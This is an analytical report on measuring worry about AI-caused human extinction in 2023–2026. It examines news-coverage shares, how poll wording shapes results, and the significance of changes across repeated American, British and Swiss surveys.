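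They also built an index of "AI anxiety", which measures how strongly headlines present AI as alien, opaque and beyond human control. The index combines nine features of each headline, based on ideas such as treating AI as a human-like agent, talk of an uncertain future and clickbait. Principal component analysis reduces the features to three components, and the index is their sum on a scale from 0 to 10. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59% overall, with a rise of 61.41% in regional newspapers and a fall of 6.82% in national ones.

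The index is weak evidence about extinction risk. A headline can score high for its style without mentioning any danger, and a sober headline about extinction risk may score low. The nine features also don't fit together very well. Their reliability score is 0.587, where 1 would mean that they all track the same thing. Before ChatGPT, the ten newspapers averaged only 27 AI headlines each, so the regional figure is probably based on few headlines. The window closed on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, but it includes the March letter and Hinton's departure from Google. The fall in the national papers therefore at least shows that a spring with many warnings need not make headlines more anxious by this measure.

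The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on how *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* discussed AI from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit argue that journalists presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain, and that this served the interests of big technology companies. The university's summary gives no counts, so the study is useful here mainly as evidence that existential fears also appeared in Dutch and Brazilian newspapers, which the English-only searches could not have shown.

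### The share of coverage about extinction

The best source for a share is the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether the text of each of their 42,853 articles described an effect of AI. The model then summarised every harm in those that did, producing 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms into categories, agreeing almost perfectly, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

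An article counts towards every category it mentions, so the shares overlap:

| Category of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including hate speech and sexual images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
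| Environmental | 1.9% |

The analysis excludes six other categories because GPT-4o's labels for them were too unreliable. "Existential" means the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The existential share was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. It was also higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), so the choice of outlets affects the result.

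The 7.2% is a share of articles that report harm. Using the same articles with other denominators gives much smaller figures:

| Denominator | Articles | Existential share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting a harm from AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Articles reporting any effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All downloaded articles that matched an AI keyword | 42,853 | 2.8% |

Even 7.2% is probably a little high. In the hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o found about 36 of the 38 real existential harms (a recall of 0.95) but wrongly added about 12 more (a precision of 0.75). The correction formula lowers the 7.2% to roughly 5% to 6%. This is only approximate because the error rates are for single harms and the share is for articles.

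The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, also appear to contain a copying mistake. They define existential threats as risks of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, which is almost word for word the definition of a different category. If the model received that text, it must have relied mostly on the category's name, and the mistake might explain some of the false hits.

A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 12,385 articles on AI harms from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used an existing list of seven kinds of risk, none of which is extinction. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which appeared in 14.4% of Australian articles, 21.4% of Israeli ones and about 19% overall. This category includes AI that pursues its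 own goals against human wishes, but also AI that is unreliable or hard to explain. Within it, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about systems that don't work well enough, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might destroy humankind. The 19% therefore can't be used as a figure for extinction. The study also isn't an independent check on the 7.2%, because it uses GDELT data for the same months and some of the same countries.

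### Did extinction dominate coverage in 2023?

In *2023*, an essay published in Techdirt as the year ended, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the idea of extinction from AI "took over" media coverage, pushed by well-funded campaigners. She supports this with examples rather than a count of articles, pointing to the two open letters, opinion pages "flooded" with doomsday theories and TIME's June cover, "The End of Humanity". People on the other side of the argument agreed about the scale, including Robert Wiblin of the careers group 80,000 Hours, whom she quotes as declaring that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

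Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, took the opposite view in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He cites a 2018 British study in which nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to the industry's products or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. As he notes, most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what happened in 2023. He also acknowledges that early work on British headlines about generative AI comes closer to Weiss-Blatt's description.

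The shares from the 27 countries are a better test, and they count against her claim. Economic harms came up in 25.3% of the articles, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%, each well ahead of extinction. Those figures pool 34 months, so they could hide a high existential share in 2023. But if the 16,312 articles were spread evenly over the period, about 5,760 appeared in 2023. Even if all 1,180 existential articles had appeared that year, they would make up only about a fifth of the 2023 articles. The real share must have been lower, since some existential articles surely appeared in 2022 or 2024.

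Dominance could also mean prominence, which a count of articles ignores. A TIME cover and a short item on a local news site each add one to the count. Some prominent articles were behind paywalls, such as the *Financial Times* piece of April 2023, "The dangerous race to God-like AI", and a sample of free sites could easily miss them. Extinction may well have been the most prominent AI risk in the news for a week or two after 30 May. Testing that would require weekly counts of front pages and opinion articles for extinction and for other AI risks.

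Neither study by Allaham and colleagues breaks its shares down by month, and both samples end in October 2024. To build a monthly series from 2022 to 2026, an analyst could search GDELT for the same keywords every month, keep a fixed list of outlets, and divide the number of extinction articles by the number of AI articles from those outlets. If a language model does the labelling, the same version should label the whole series, because a change of model partway through could look like a change in the news.

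## Choosing the poll question

Unlike attention, worry has to be measured with polls, and in 2023 the results depended heavily on the question. Between April and July, four polls about AI and the future of humanity produced headline figures from 4% to 70% among Americans.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, found that 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Ipsos (2023), working for the news agency Reuters, found that 61% thought AI might put humankind's future at risk. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution, reports that 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. YouGov carried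 out that poll.

| Poll in 2023 | Respondents | Question | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Two levels of concern, two of little or no concern, unsure | 46% concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults | "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" | One choice from five named threats and "some other cause" | 4% chose AI |
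| Rethink Priorities, April | The same 2,444 | How likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | A scale that starts at "not at all likely" | Moderately likely or more: 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| Ipsos, 9–15 May | 4,415 adults | Whether AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" | Strongly or somewhat agree, somewhat or strongly disagree, don't know | 61% agreed |
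| AIPI, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Agree or disagree; 19% did neither | 70% agreed |

Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own. Rethink Priorities gives both 14 and 21 April as the date of its poll. AIPI's sample is the smallest and has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance explains very little of the spread.

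### Picking one danger or rating each

The YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls both asked about extinction, less than three weeks apart. Most of the gap between YouGov's 46% and Rethink Priorities' 4% comes from the format. Rethink Priorities let each person choose only one threat. Nuclear war took 42%, and a pandemic got only 8%, three years after Covid. The 4% leaves out anyone who thought AI was the second most likely cause, so it could be the same whether most people dismissed the danger from AI or ranked it just below nuclear war.

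YouGov ran a follow-up poll on 7–11 April in which respondents rated nine possible causes of extinction separately. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about a world war. AI came fifth at 46%, behind pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion came last at 25%, which gives an idea of how much concern this format produces about a danger that few people can have thought about much.

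The word "concern" is also vague. Rethink Priorities points out that a respondent could read YouGov's question as asking how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and probability separately, and 72% of its respondents said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI having negative effects of any kind.

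Answers about probability depend on the time limit. In its follow-up, YouGov asked, with no time limit, how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities set a limit, 22% said at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10. The wording of the scales probably explains part of the gap between the two polls, since "moderately likely" may sound stronger than "somewhat likely".

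Numerical answers depend just as much on how the question is asked. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024), the polling firm Public First asked Americans in March 2023 for the risk that AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years. It offered six options, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities let people give any percentage for extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

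### Agreeing with a statement

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially when they have no view of their own. Ipsos gave respondents four statements, all critical of AI or of companies that replace workers with it, and agreement ranged from 52% to 67%. This agreement bias would have raised all four figures. Pollsters usually check for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement, but Ipsos gave all 4,415 people the same version.

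Agreement bias is weaker when people already have an opinion. In the same poll, 82% of Republicans but only 26% of Democrats agreed that spending proposed by Democrats was reckless and unnecessary. The bias is therefore likely to be larger on AI, where 17% answered "don't know".

The Ipsos statement is also easy to accept. It never mentions extinction, and it contains both "could" and "may", so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can honestly agree. The headline of Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), a reprint of the Reuters story, omits both words. The story reports that 61% believe AI could threaten civilisation, a word that Ipsos didn't use. The Ipsos poll is evidently the one that the Center for AI Safety cited in its press release two weeks later.

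The center's own statement is about priorities, so someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely can still agree with it because they want governments to guard against the risk. Three American polls used the statement that summer. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from 1–5 June, found 55% agreeing, 18% disagreeing and 27% unsure. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing on 2–3 June. Seven weeks later, AIPI found 70% agreeing and 11% disagreeing.

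The 15-point difference between the June and July polls may not reflect a rise in worry of that size. YouGov sampled adult citizens in June, while AIPI sampled voters in July. AIPI also asked about many other dangers of AI, which could have raised agreement if those questions came first. AIPI had a reason to publish high figures, since its stated mission is to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns", although YouGov did the interviewing for both polls.

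Another AIPI figure shows how much the answer options matter. AIPI reports that 76% of voters believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In AI Impacts' list, that 76% is the sum of respondents who were extremely (24%), very (19%) and somewhat (33%) concerned. The only lower option listed is "not at all". YouGov's April scale had two concerned and two unconcerned answers, and 23% of respondents chose the milder unconcerned one. Some of them would presumably have chosen "somewhat" on AIPI's scale.

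The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. A UK government survey found agreement with the extinction statement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and Public First found 48% in Britain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 93% agreement among people at a Harvard book talk on the subject, surveyed before the talk began. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

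### YouGov changes its questionnaire

Critics of the 3 April poll objected to the questions that came before the one on extinction. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. It had then asked about the pause proposed in the March open letter, quoting the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Either question could have made respondents anxious.

For the follow-up, YouGov dropped the question on intelligence and moved the question on a pause to after those on extinction. It began by asking about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI among the nine causes. Respondents could also say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10% did. YouGov asked only the rest how concerned they were. Of all 1,000 citizens in the sample, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% on 3 April, for a total of 46%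 both times.

YouGov also tested whether naming the letter's signatories had raised support for a pause. It divided the sample at random among three wordings:

| Wording of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April: "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed, and why | 69% | 13% |
| Follow-up: the same wording | 61% | 19% |
| Follow-up: no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
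| Follow-up: the letter, plus its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, which is fair for large effects. But each wording went to only about 330 people, so the poll could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points. The biggest gap in the table, from 69% to 61%, is between two polls with identical wording. YouGov notes that the earlier poll came soon after the letter's release. The new question order and the switch from adults to citizens may also have contributed.

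Rethink Priorities used even more neutral wording. It mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added the opposing view of others and allowed a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed. Naming the signatories may therefore have raised support by a few points, which is small compared with the 42-point gap between YouGov's concern question and Rethink Priorities' list.

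### Are these real beliefs?

One objection to all these figures is that many respondents had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. Rethink Priorities itself warned that polls on the subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". AI was still unfamiliar to many people. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about it rose only from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in early August 2023.

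Respondents also had different kinds of AI in mind. When YouGov asked in August what kind of AI people thought of first, the most common answer was robots (20%), ahead of text generators (13%) and chatbots (10%), according to AI Impacts. A pollster's description of AI can determine which kind respondents think of. Monmouth University, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", found in January that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Rethink Priorities found 48% in April, though it also offered a wider range of answers.

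Some poll answers contradict each other. Early in YouGov's follow-up, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, even though "any cause" includes AI. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a detailed scenario more convincing than a vague one. Polls also gave conflicting results before ChatGPT. In 2017, half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but in a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, respondents ranked AI near the bottom of 15 global risks.

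One reply to the objection is that the results replicate. YouGov's 46% held up on a rebuilt questionnaire within days, and when YouGov repeated the original question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, 43% were concerned. The Ipsos items seem just as stable. In a later poll described by Government Technology, 58% feared that AI could risk the future of humankind, compared with 61% in May 2023. If people were answering at random, their answers would be spread evenly across the options, and they aren't.

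However, a stable total doesn't prove that individuals hold stable beliefs. If most people with no opinion react to the phrase "end of the human race" by choosing "somewhat concerned", every poll will find about the same share of people concerned. Interviewing the same people twice would show whether their beliefs are stable, because respondents who invent an answer each time should often change it.

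Differences between groups help only partly. In the follow-up, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Experience with the tools may explain some of this gap. But adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and the age gap was about as wide for asteroids and aliens. If AI users are mostly young, part of their extra concern is probably a general readiness to say they are concerned.

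Open-ended questions are a better test than lists, because respondents who name AI unprompted can't have got the idea from the questionnaire. *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Elsey and Moss estimate from the answers that 9% of the public would name AI, while 17% had picked it from YouGov's list in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had earlier used the same method and found about 7% among Americans and 11% among the Dutch.

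Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for the lower figure. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. Rethink Priorities had looked for such embarrassment in April 2023 by asking people to guess how many others expected extinction from AI within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they expected it themselves. Some people may have hidden their own view, or people may have overestimated how many others expected extinction.

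The objection applies only to the large figures. YouGov's 46% is best read as the share of Americans who will express concern once a pollster raises the subject. Some of that concern existed beforehand, and the 7% who named AI unprompted are a minimum estimate of it, because each person could list only three dangers.

### Matching the question to the purpose

| To find out | Ask | Poor substitute |
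|---|---|---|
| Whether people already think of AI as a danger | An open question with no list | Any question that mentions AI |
| How AI compares with other dangers | For a rating of every danger on one list | A single choice, which hides second places |
| How probable people think extinction is | For a likelihood by a stated year | "Concern", which mixes probability with dread |
| How much AI troubles people day to day | How often they worry about it | Agreement with an alarming statement |
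| What people want governments to do | About a specific policy, with arguments from both sides or neither | Agreement that extinction should be a priority |

An analyst should also read the whole questionnaire before using a figure, to see what respondents had just read, how many of the options count as concern, and how many people said they didn't know. If a sponsor has published only a press release, the analyst should treat its figures with caution until the exact wording is available.

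Polls that use different questions can't be joined into a trend, even when their headlines sound alike. In January 2023, 55% of Americans told Monmouth's telephone interviewers that they were worried about AI as a threat to human existence. YouGov's online figure in April was 46%. A chart joining the two would show worry falling by nine points during the months when GPT-4 and the open letter came out.

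## Measuring change in worry with repeated polls

Every poll result has three parts:

result = true share + effect of the method + chance

A poll's result depends partly on its method, which includes the wording, the answer options, the earlier questions, and how the pollster recruits and weights respondents. Nobody knows the exact size of this effect for a given poll. But if a pollster asks a comparable sample the same question a year later, the effect should be about the same, so subtracting one result from the other cancels most of it. The difference reflects the change in opinion plus chance variation, whose likely size an analyst can calculate.

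If a pollster keeps the wording identical but switches from telephone to online interviews, or from all adults to citizens only, the effects of its method no longer fully cancel when one result is subtracted from the other.

Few poll series on AI meet both conditions. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* names two recurring YouGov surveys as among the few sources on American attitudes over time. One asks workers about automation of their jobs and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither measures worry about extinction.

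### The margin of error of a difference

A poll's margin of error is the range around its result that would contain the true share in 95 of 100 samples. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

A difference between two polls has a larger margin, because chance affects both of them:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

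Two polls of 1,000 people with results near 50% each have a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the difference between them has a margin of 4.4 points. A rise from 46% to 50% could therefore be due to chance, even though it is larger than either poll's own margin. For two polls of equal size, the margin of the difference is about 1.4 times the margin of either poll.

These formulas understate the margin of error for most real polls. Pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in their sample, which makes the result less precise. The usual approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of weights that average 1. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 U.S. citizens, gives *s* as 0.851. The multiplier is therefore 1.31, which raises the simple margin of 2.9 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov reports. The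 poll is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 650 people. The calculations below use 1.31 unless the pollster's own margin implies a different multiplier.

Even the corrected margin of error covers only random sampling error, not the effects of a changed questionnaire or of a panel whose volunteers differ from the public in ways that weighting can't fix.

### Britain since 2016

The British series asks respondents to pick, from a list, up to three dangers they think are most likely to cause human extinction. One option is "Robots / artificial intelligence". YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults, and YouGov (2023) gives the 2016 and 2023 results for AI. The other 2016 figures below are calculated from changes that YouGov reported in 2022.

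| Picked as a likely cause of extinction | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% |

The date of the middle reading is uncertain, although the figure for AI is 7% either way. The 2023 article gives the date as February 2022, but the published tables put the interviews on 21–23 January. The article also says that AI was the only cause to gain support over the following 15 months, although nuclear war rose from 43% in the January tables to 55%. A second poll in late February, after Russia invaded Ukraine, would explain both discrepancies, because fear of nuclear war could already have risen by then. If there was no such poll, the article is wrong that only AI gained support.

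The change from 5% to 7% is too small to interpret. If the 2016 sample was as large as the one in 2022, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points. The series therefore shows almost no movement in six years and then a rise of 10 points.

A larger share of people named AI as a danger, but the share expecting extinction did not rise. In January 2022, 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and YouGov reports 9–11% for the two years. Because each person could pick only three dangers, the share picking AI can also rise when people stop picking another danger. The share picking climate change fell four points, though a change of that size could be chance.

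### Testing the rise from 7% to 17%

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if the true share had not changed. YouGov's article gives no sample size for 2023, so the test below assumes 1,000 respondents. This is fewer than in 2022 and makes a significant result less likely.

1. Find the difference: 0.17 − 0.07 = 0.10.
2. Assume that nothing changed, and pool the two polls to estimate the single true share: (0.07 × 1,747 + 0.17 × 1,000) / 2,747 = 0.106.
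3. Calculate the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance: √( 0.106 × 0.894 × (1/1,747 + 1/1,000) ) = 0.0122.
4. Correct for weighting: 0.0122 × 1.31 = 0.0160.
5. Divide the difference by the standard error: 0.10 / 0.0160 = 6.2.

Chance alone exceeds the conventional threshold of 1.96 in one test in 20, and produces a value as large as 6.2 in fewer than one in a billion. Rounding makes little difference, since the result would still be about 5.6 if the unrounded readings were 7.49% and 16.5%.

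The likely size of the rise is more useful than knowing whether chance could explain it. The formula for the margin of error of a difference, with the same correction, gives 3.4 points, so the rise was probably between 6.6 and 13.4 points. The assumed sample size doesn't need to be exact, because chance would become a plausible explanation only if the 2023 poll had fewer than about 100 respondents.

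### Calls for government plans

The British polls also ask whether the government should develop "realistic contingency plans" for each danger. Respondents answer separately for each one, so supporting one plan doesn't limit their support for another. The 2016 figures for dangers other than AI again come from reported changes.

| Wants a government plan for | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
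| Robots or AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |
| A pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| Climate change | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% |

The 2023 article reports a 20-point rise to 64% for AI, which implies 44% in 2022. Rounding or the possible second poll in February could explain the one-point difference.

Sixteen points of the 37-point rise since 2016 came before ChatGPT existed. YouGov called this the biggest single change in its 2022 results. Part of it may reflect people wanting more planning of any kind after Covid, since support for a pandemic plan rose 11 points and support for a climate plan rose 6. But the AI increase was larger, so some of it was probably specific to AI. By early 2022, more people were willing to prepare for AI, even though the share ranking it among the most likely causes of extinction had barely grown.

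The events of 2023 can explain at most about 21 points of the 37-point change between the 2016 and 2023 polls, because the rest had already happened by the 2022 poll. Without the 2022 poll, an analyst might credit all 37 points to those events.

### Two American telephone polls, eight years apart

The Monmouth series has only two polls. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports interviews with 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and Monmouth University (2023) reports interviews with 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023. Interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

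| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

Total worry rose from 44% to 55%. The total alone does not show that nearly all the movement was at the two ends of the scale, where the share giving the calmest answer fell by 11 points and the share giving the most worried answer rose by 9.

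Monmouth reported a margin of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 points for 2023. Only the 2023 margin includes a correction for the sample design, and it implies that the 805 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 300. Applying the same correction to 2015 gives a margin of error of 7.6 points for the change between the two polls. The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

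Other opinions about AI barely changed. The share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting damage to jobs and the economy from 72% to 73%. This suggests that people became more afraid of extinction without becoming more negative about AI in general. However, the 2023 questionnaire included new questions about ChatGPT, cheating at school and a federal regulator. These came after the questions whose answers barely changed but before the one on extinction, so they may have caused some of the rise.

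The share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI also rose, from 12% in 2015 to 35% in 2023. That doesn't explain the worry in any simple way, because in both years people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little.

The second poll was taken two months after ChatGPT's release, before GPT-4 and both open statements. The spring's warnings therefore can't have caused the rise in worry, which could have happened at any time in the previous eight years.

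### The American question on the end of the human race

The American series repeats the question on the end of the human race from YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023.

| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
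| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that summarised the poll, and the two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). The margins below assume that the March 2025 poll had about 1,100 respondents.

| Comparison | Change in points | Margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 | 3.0 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | 4.7 |
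| March to June 2025 | +6 | 5.4 |
| April 2023 to June 2025 | −3 | 3.9 |

The fall during 2024 is clearly larger than chance would explain. The recovery in spring 2025 is only just statistically significant, and rounding alone could put it below the threshold. It is more believable because answers to another question moved the same way. The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Comparing only April 2023 with June 2025 would suggest no change, and would miss a fall of about ten points and a recovery of most of that loss.

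Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison between April 2023 and June 2025 comes from the June 2025 poll, which was smaller. The April 2023 poll had 20,810 respondents, and interviewing another 20,000 people then would not have narrowed the uncertainty noticeably.

The samples also differ more than the wording does. The early polls covered all adults, while the June 2025 poll covered only adult citizens. Questions asked earlier in the survey seem to have made little difference to the answers in April 2023, but those in a later questionnaire might have a larger effect.

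YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on that 19-point rise would be about 10 points, so the rise is real. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, the rise among liberals would add almost five points to the 2023 total and put the national figure at roughly 48% to 51%. A shift among moderates could move this estimate several points either way.

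Other recent polls can't extend the series. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That is 30 points above the 43% of June 2025, but the difference can't be read as a rise over those 15 months because the pollster and the question both changed. YouGov also asked a near-identical question about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were concerned. That result is unsuitable too, because respondents could have had nuclear weapons in mind.

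### Surveys on both sides of ChatGPT's release

Pollsters first asked the American question too late to measure what changed when ChatGPT was released, but a few academic teams had asked about AI before the release and asked again in 2023.

The closest to worry is the AI, Morality and Sentience survey, described by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021, and 1,169 in April and May 2023. They recruited both samples in the same way, matched them to the census and excluded anyone who had taken part before. Three statements concerned danger:

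| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to…" | 2021 | 2023 | Change in points | Margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future generations of people" | 69.2% | 74.7% | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| "people in the USA" | 64.5% | 70.4% | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| "me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% | 8.0 | 5.2 |

All three rises exceed the margin. Harm can mean anything from a lost job to extinction, so the rises are evidence of worry about AI risk in general. Most people already agreed in 2021, before the subject was prominent, and the biggest rise was on the statement that had the least agreement then. The 17 months between the surveys also included the argument in summer 2022 over a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot was sentient, so ChatGPT may not account for all of the change.

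The same survey shows the danger of testing many questions. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, a statistically significant change when tested alone. The change narrowly missed significance once Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The correction is needed because the 2021 survey had 86 questions, and about four would have shown significant changes by chance even if no opinion had changed.

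Between May and July 2023 they asked another 1,099 people the American question on the end of the human race, and 51.5% were concerned. That is 5.5 points above the April poll, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Opinion may have shifted in those weeks, but the November reading was 43%, so the different panel and questionnaire probably explain much of the gap. But the two pollsters agreed almost exactly on support for a six-month pause, at 69.1% and 69%. The effect of changing pollster is evidently hard to predict, and on extinction it was as large as the change the survey had measured since 2021.

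*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swiss study in which a polling company interviewed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both times, the company asked the same questions about whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as granting loans, diagnosing illness and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

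This is good evidence that the Swiss became warier of AI, but not that they became more afraid of extinction. Before answering, respondents read a definition that excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as the computers in the *Terminator* films and *2001*. Because the study measures opinion about loan software, it can be a useful check, showing that wariness grew even with the fear of superhuman machines deliberately left out.

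Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Americans in March 2021 and April 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Agreement that AGI is possible rose, and opposition to giving it human rights grew stronger. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports no significant change in views on whether anyone should build AGI.

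Their samples are weak for measuring change. Each had only about 500 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two percentages near 50% is over 6 points before any correction for weighting, and the study could easily have missed a moderate shift. The first sample came from Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, so the researchers drew the second from Prolific, where registered volunteers answer for pay. Any change between the waves could therefore be a difference between the two kinds of respondent.

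Jason Jones also ran a weekly American poll on support for AI development, but it stopped before ChatGPT's release. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) recalls preparing it by hand every Monday and posting his last update in April 2022, seven months before the release. Average support was then 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, about half a point above neutral. In April 2024 he began an automated daily poll with 11 new respondents a day, and average support in its first month was about one point above neutral.

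Joining the weekly and daily results would suggest that support for AI doubled while other surveys found growing wariness. The difference in question wording is a more likely explanation. The weekly question asked how much people opposed or supported AI development, while the daily one asks how much they agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence", which invites agreement.

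In the daily series, where the question stays the same, support fell from 0.99 above neutral in the first month to 0.46 in May 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then declined. A daily poll like this one in 2023 could have dated the rise in worry to within a few weeks.

Some surveys that span the release found no change. In Morning Consult (2023), 47% of American adults said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021. This question measures self-reported knowledge rather than worry, so the result doesn't contradict the others, but it shows that some survey answers can stay the same through a year of heavy publicity.

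### Concern against excitement

A question about AI in general provides a check on the extinction series. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, according to AI Impacts, 37% of 10,260 respondents were more concerned, 18% more excited and 45% equally both.

In the later polls reported by Pew Research Center (2025), the concerned share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 51% in August 2024. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports 50% in June 2025, from a sample of 5,023. The 14-point rise in under eight months is far larger than chance would be likely to produce in samples of this size, and the share then stayed nearly stable for two years.

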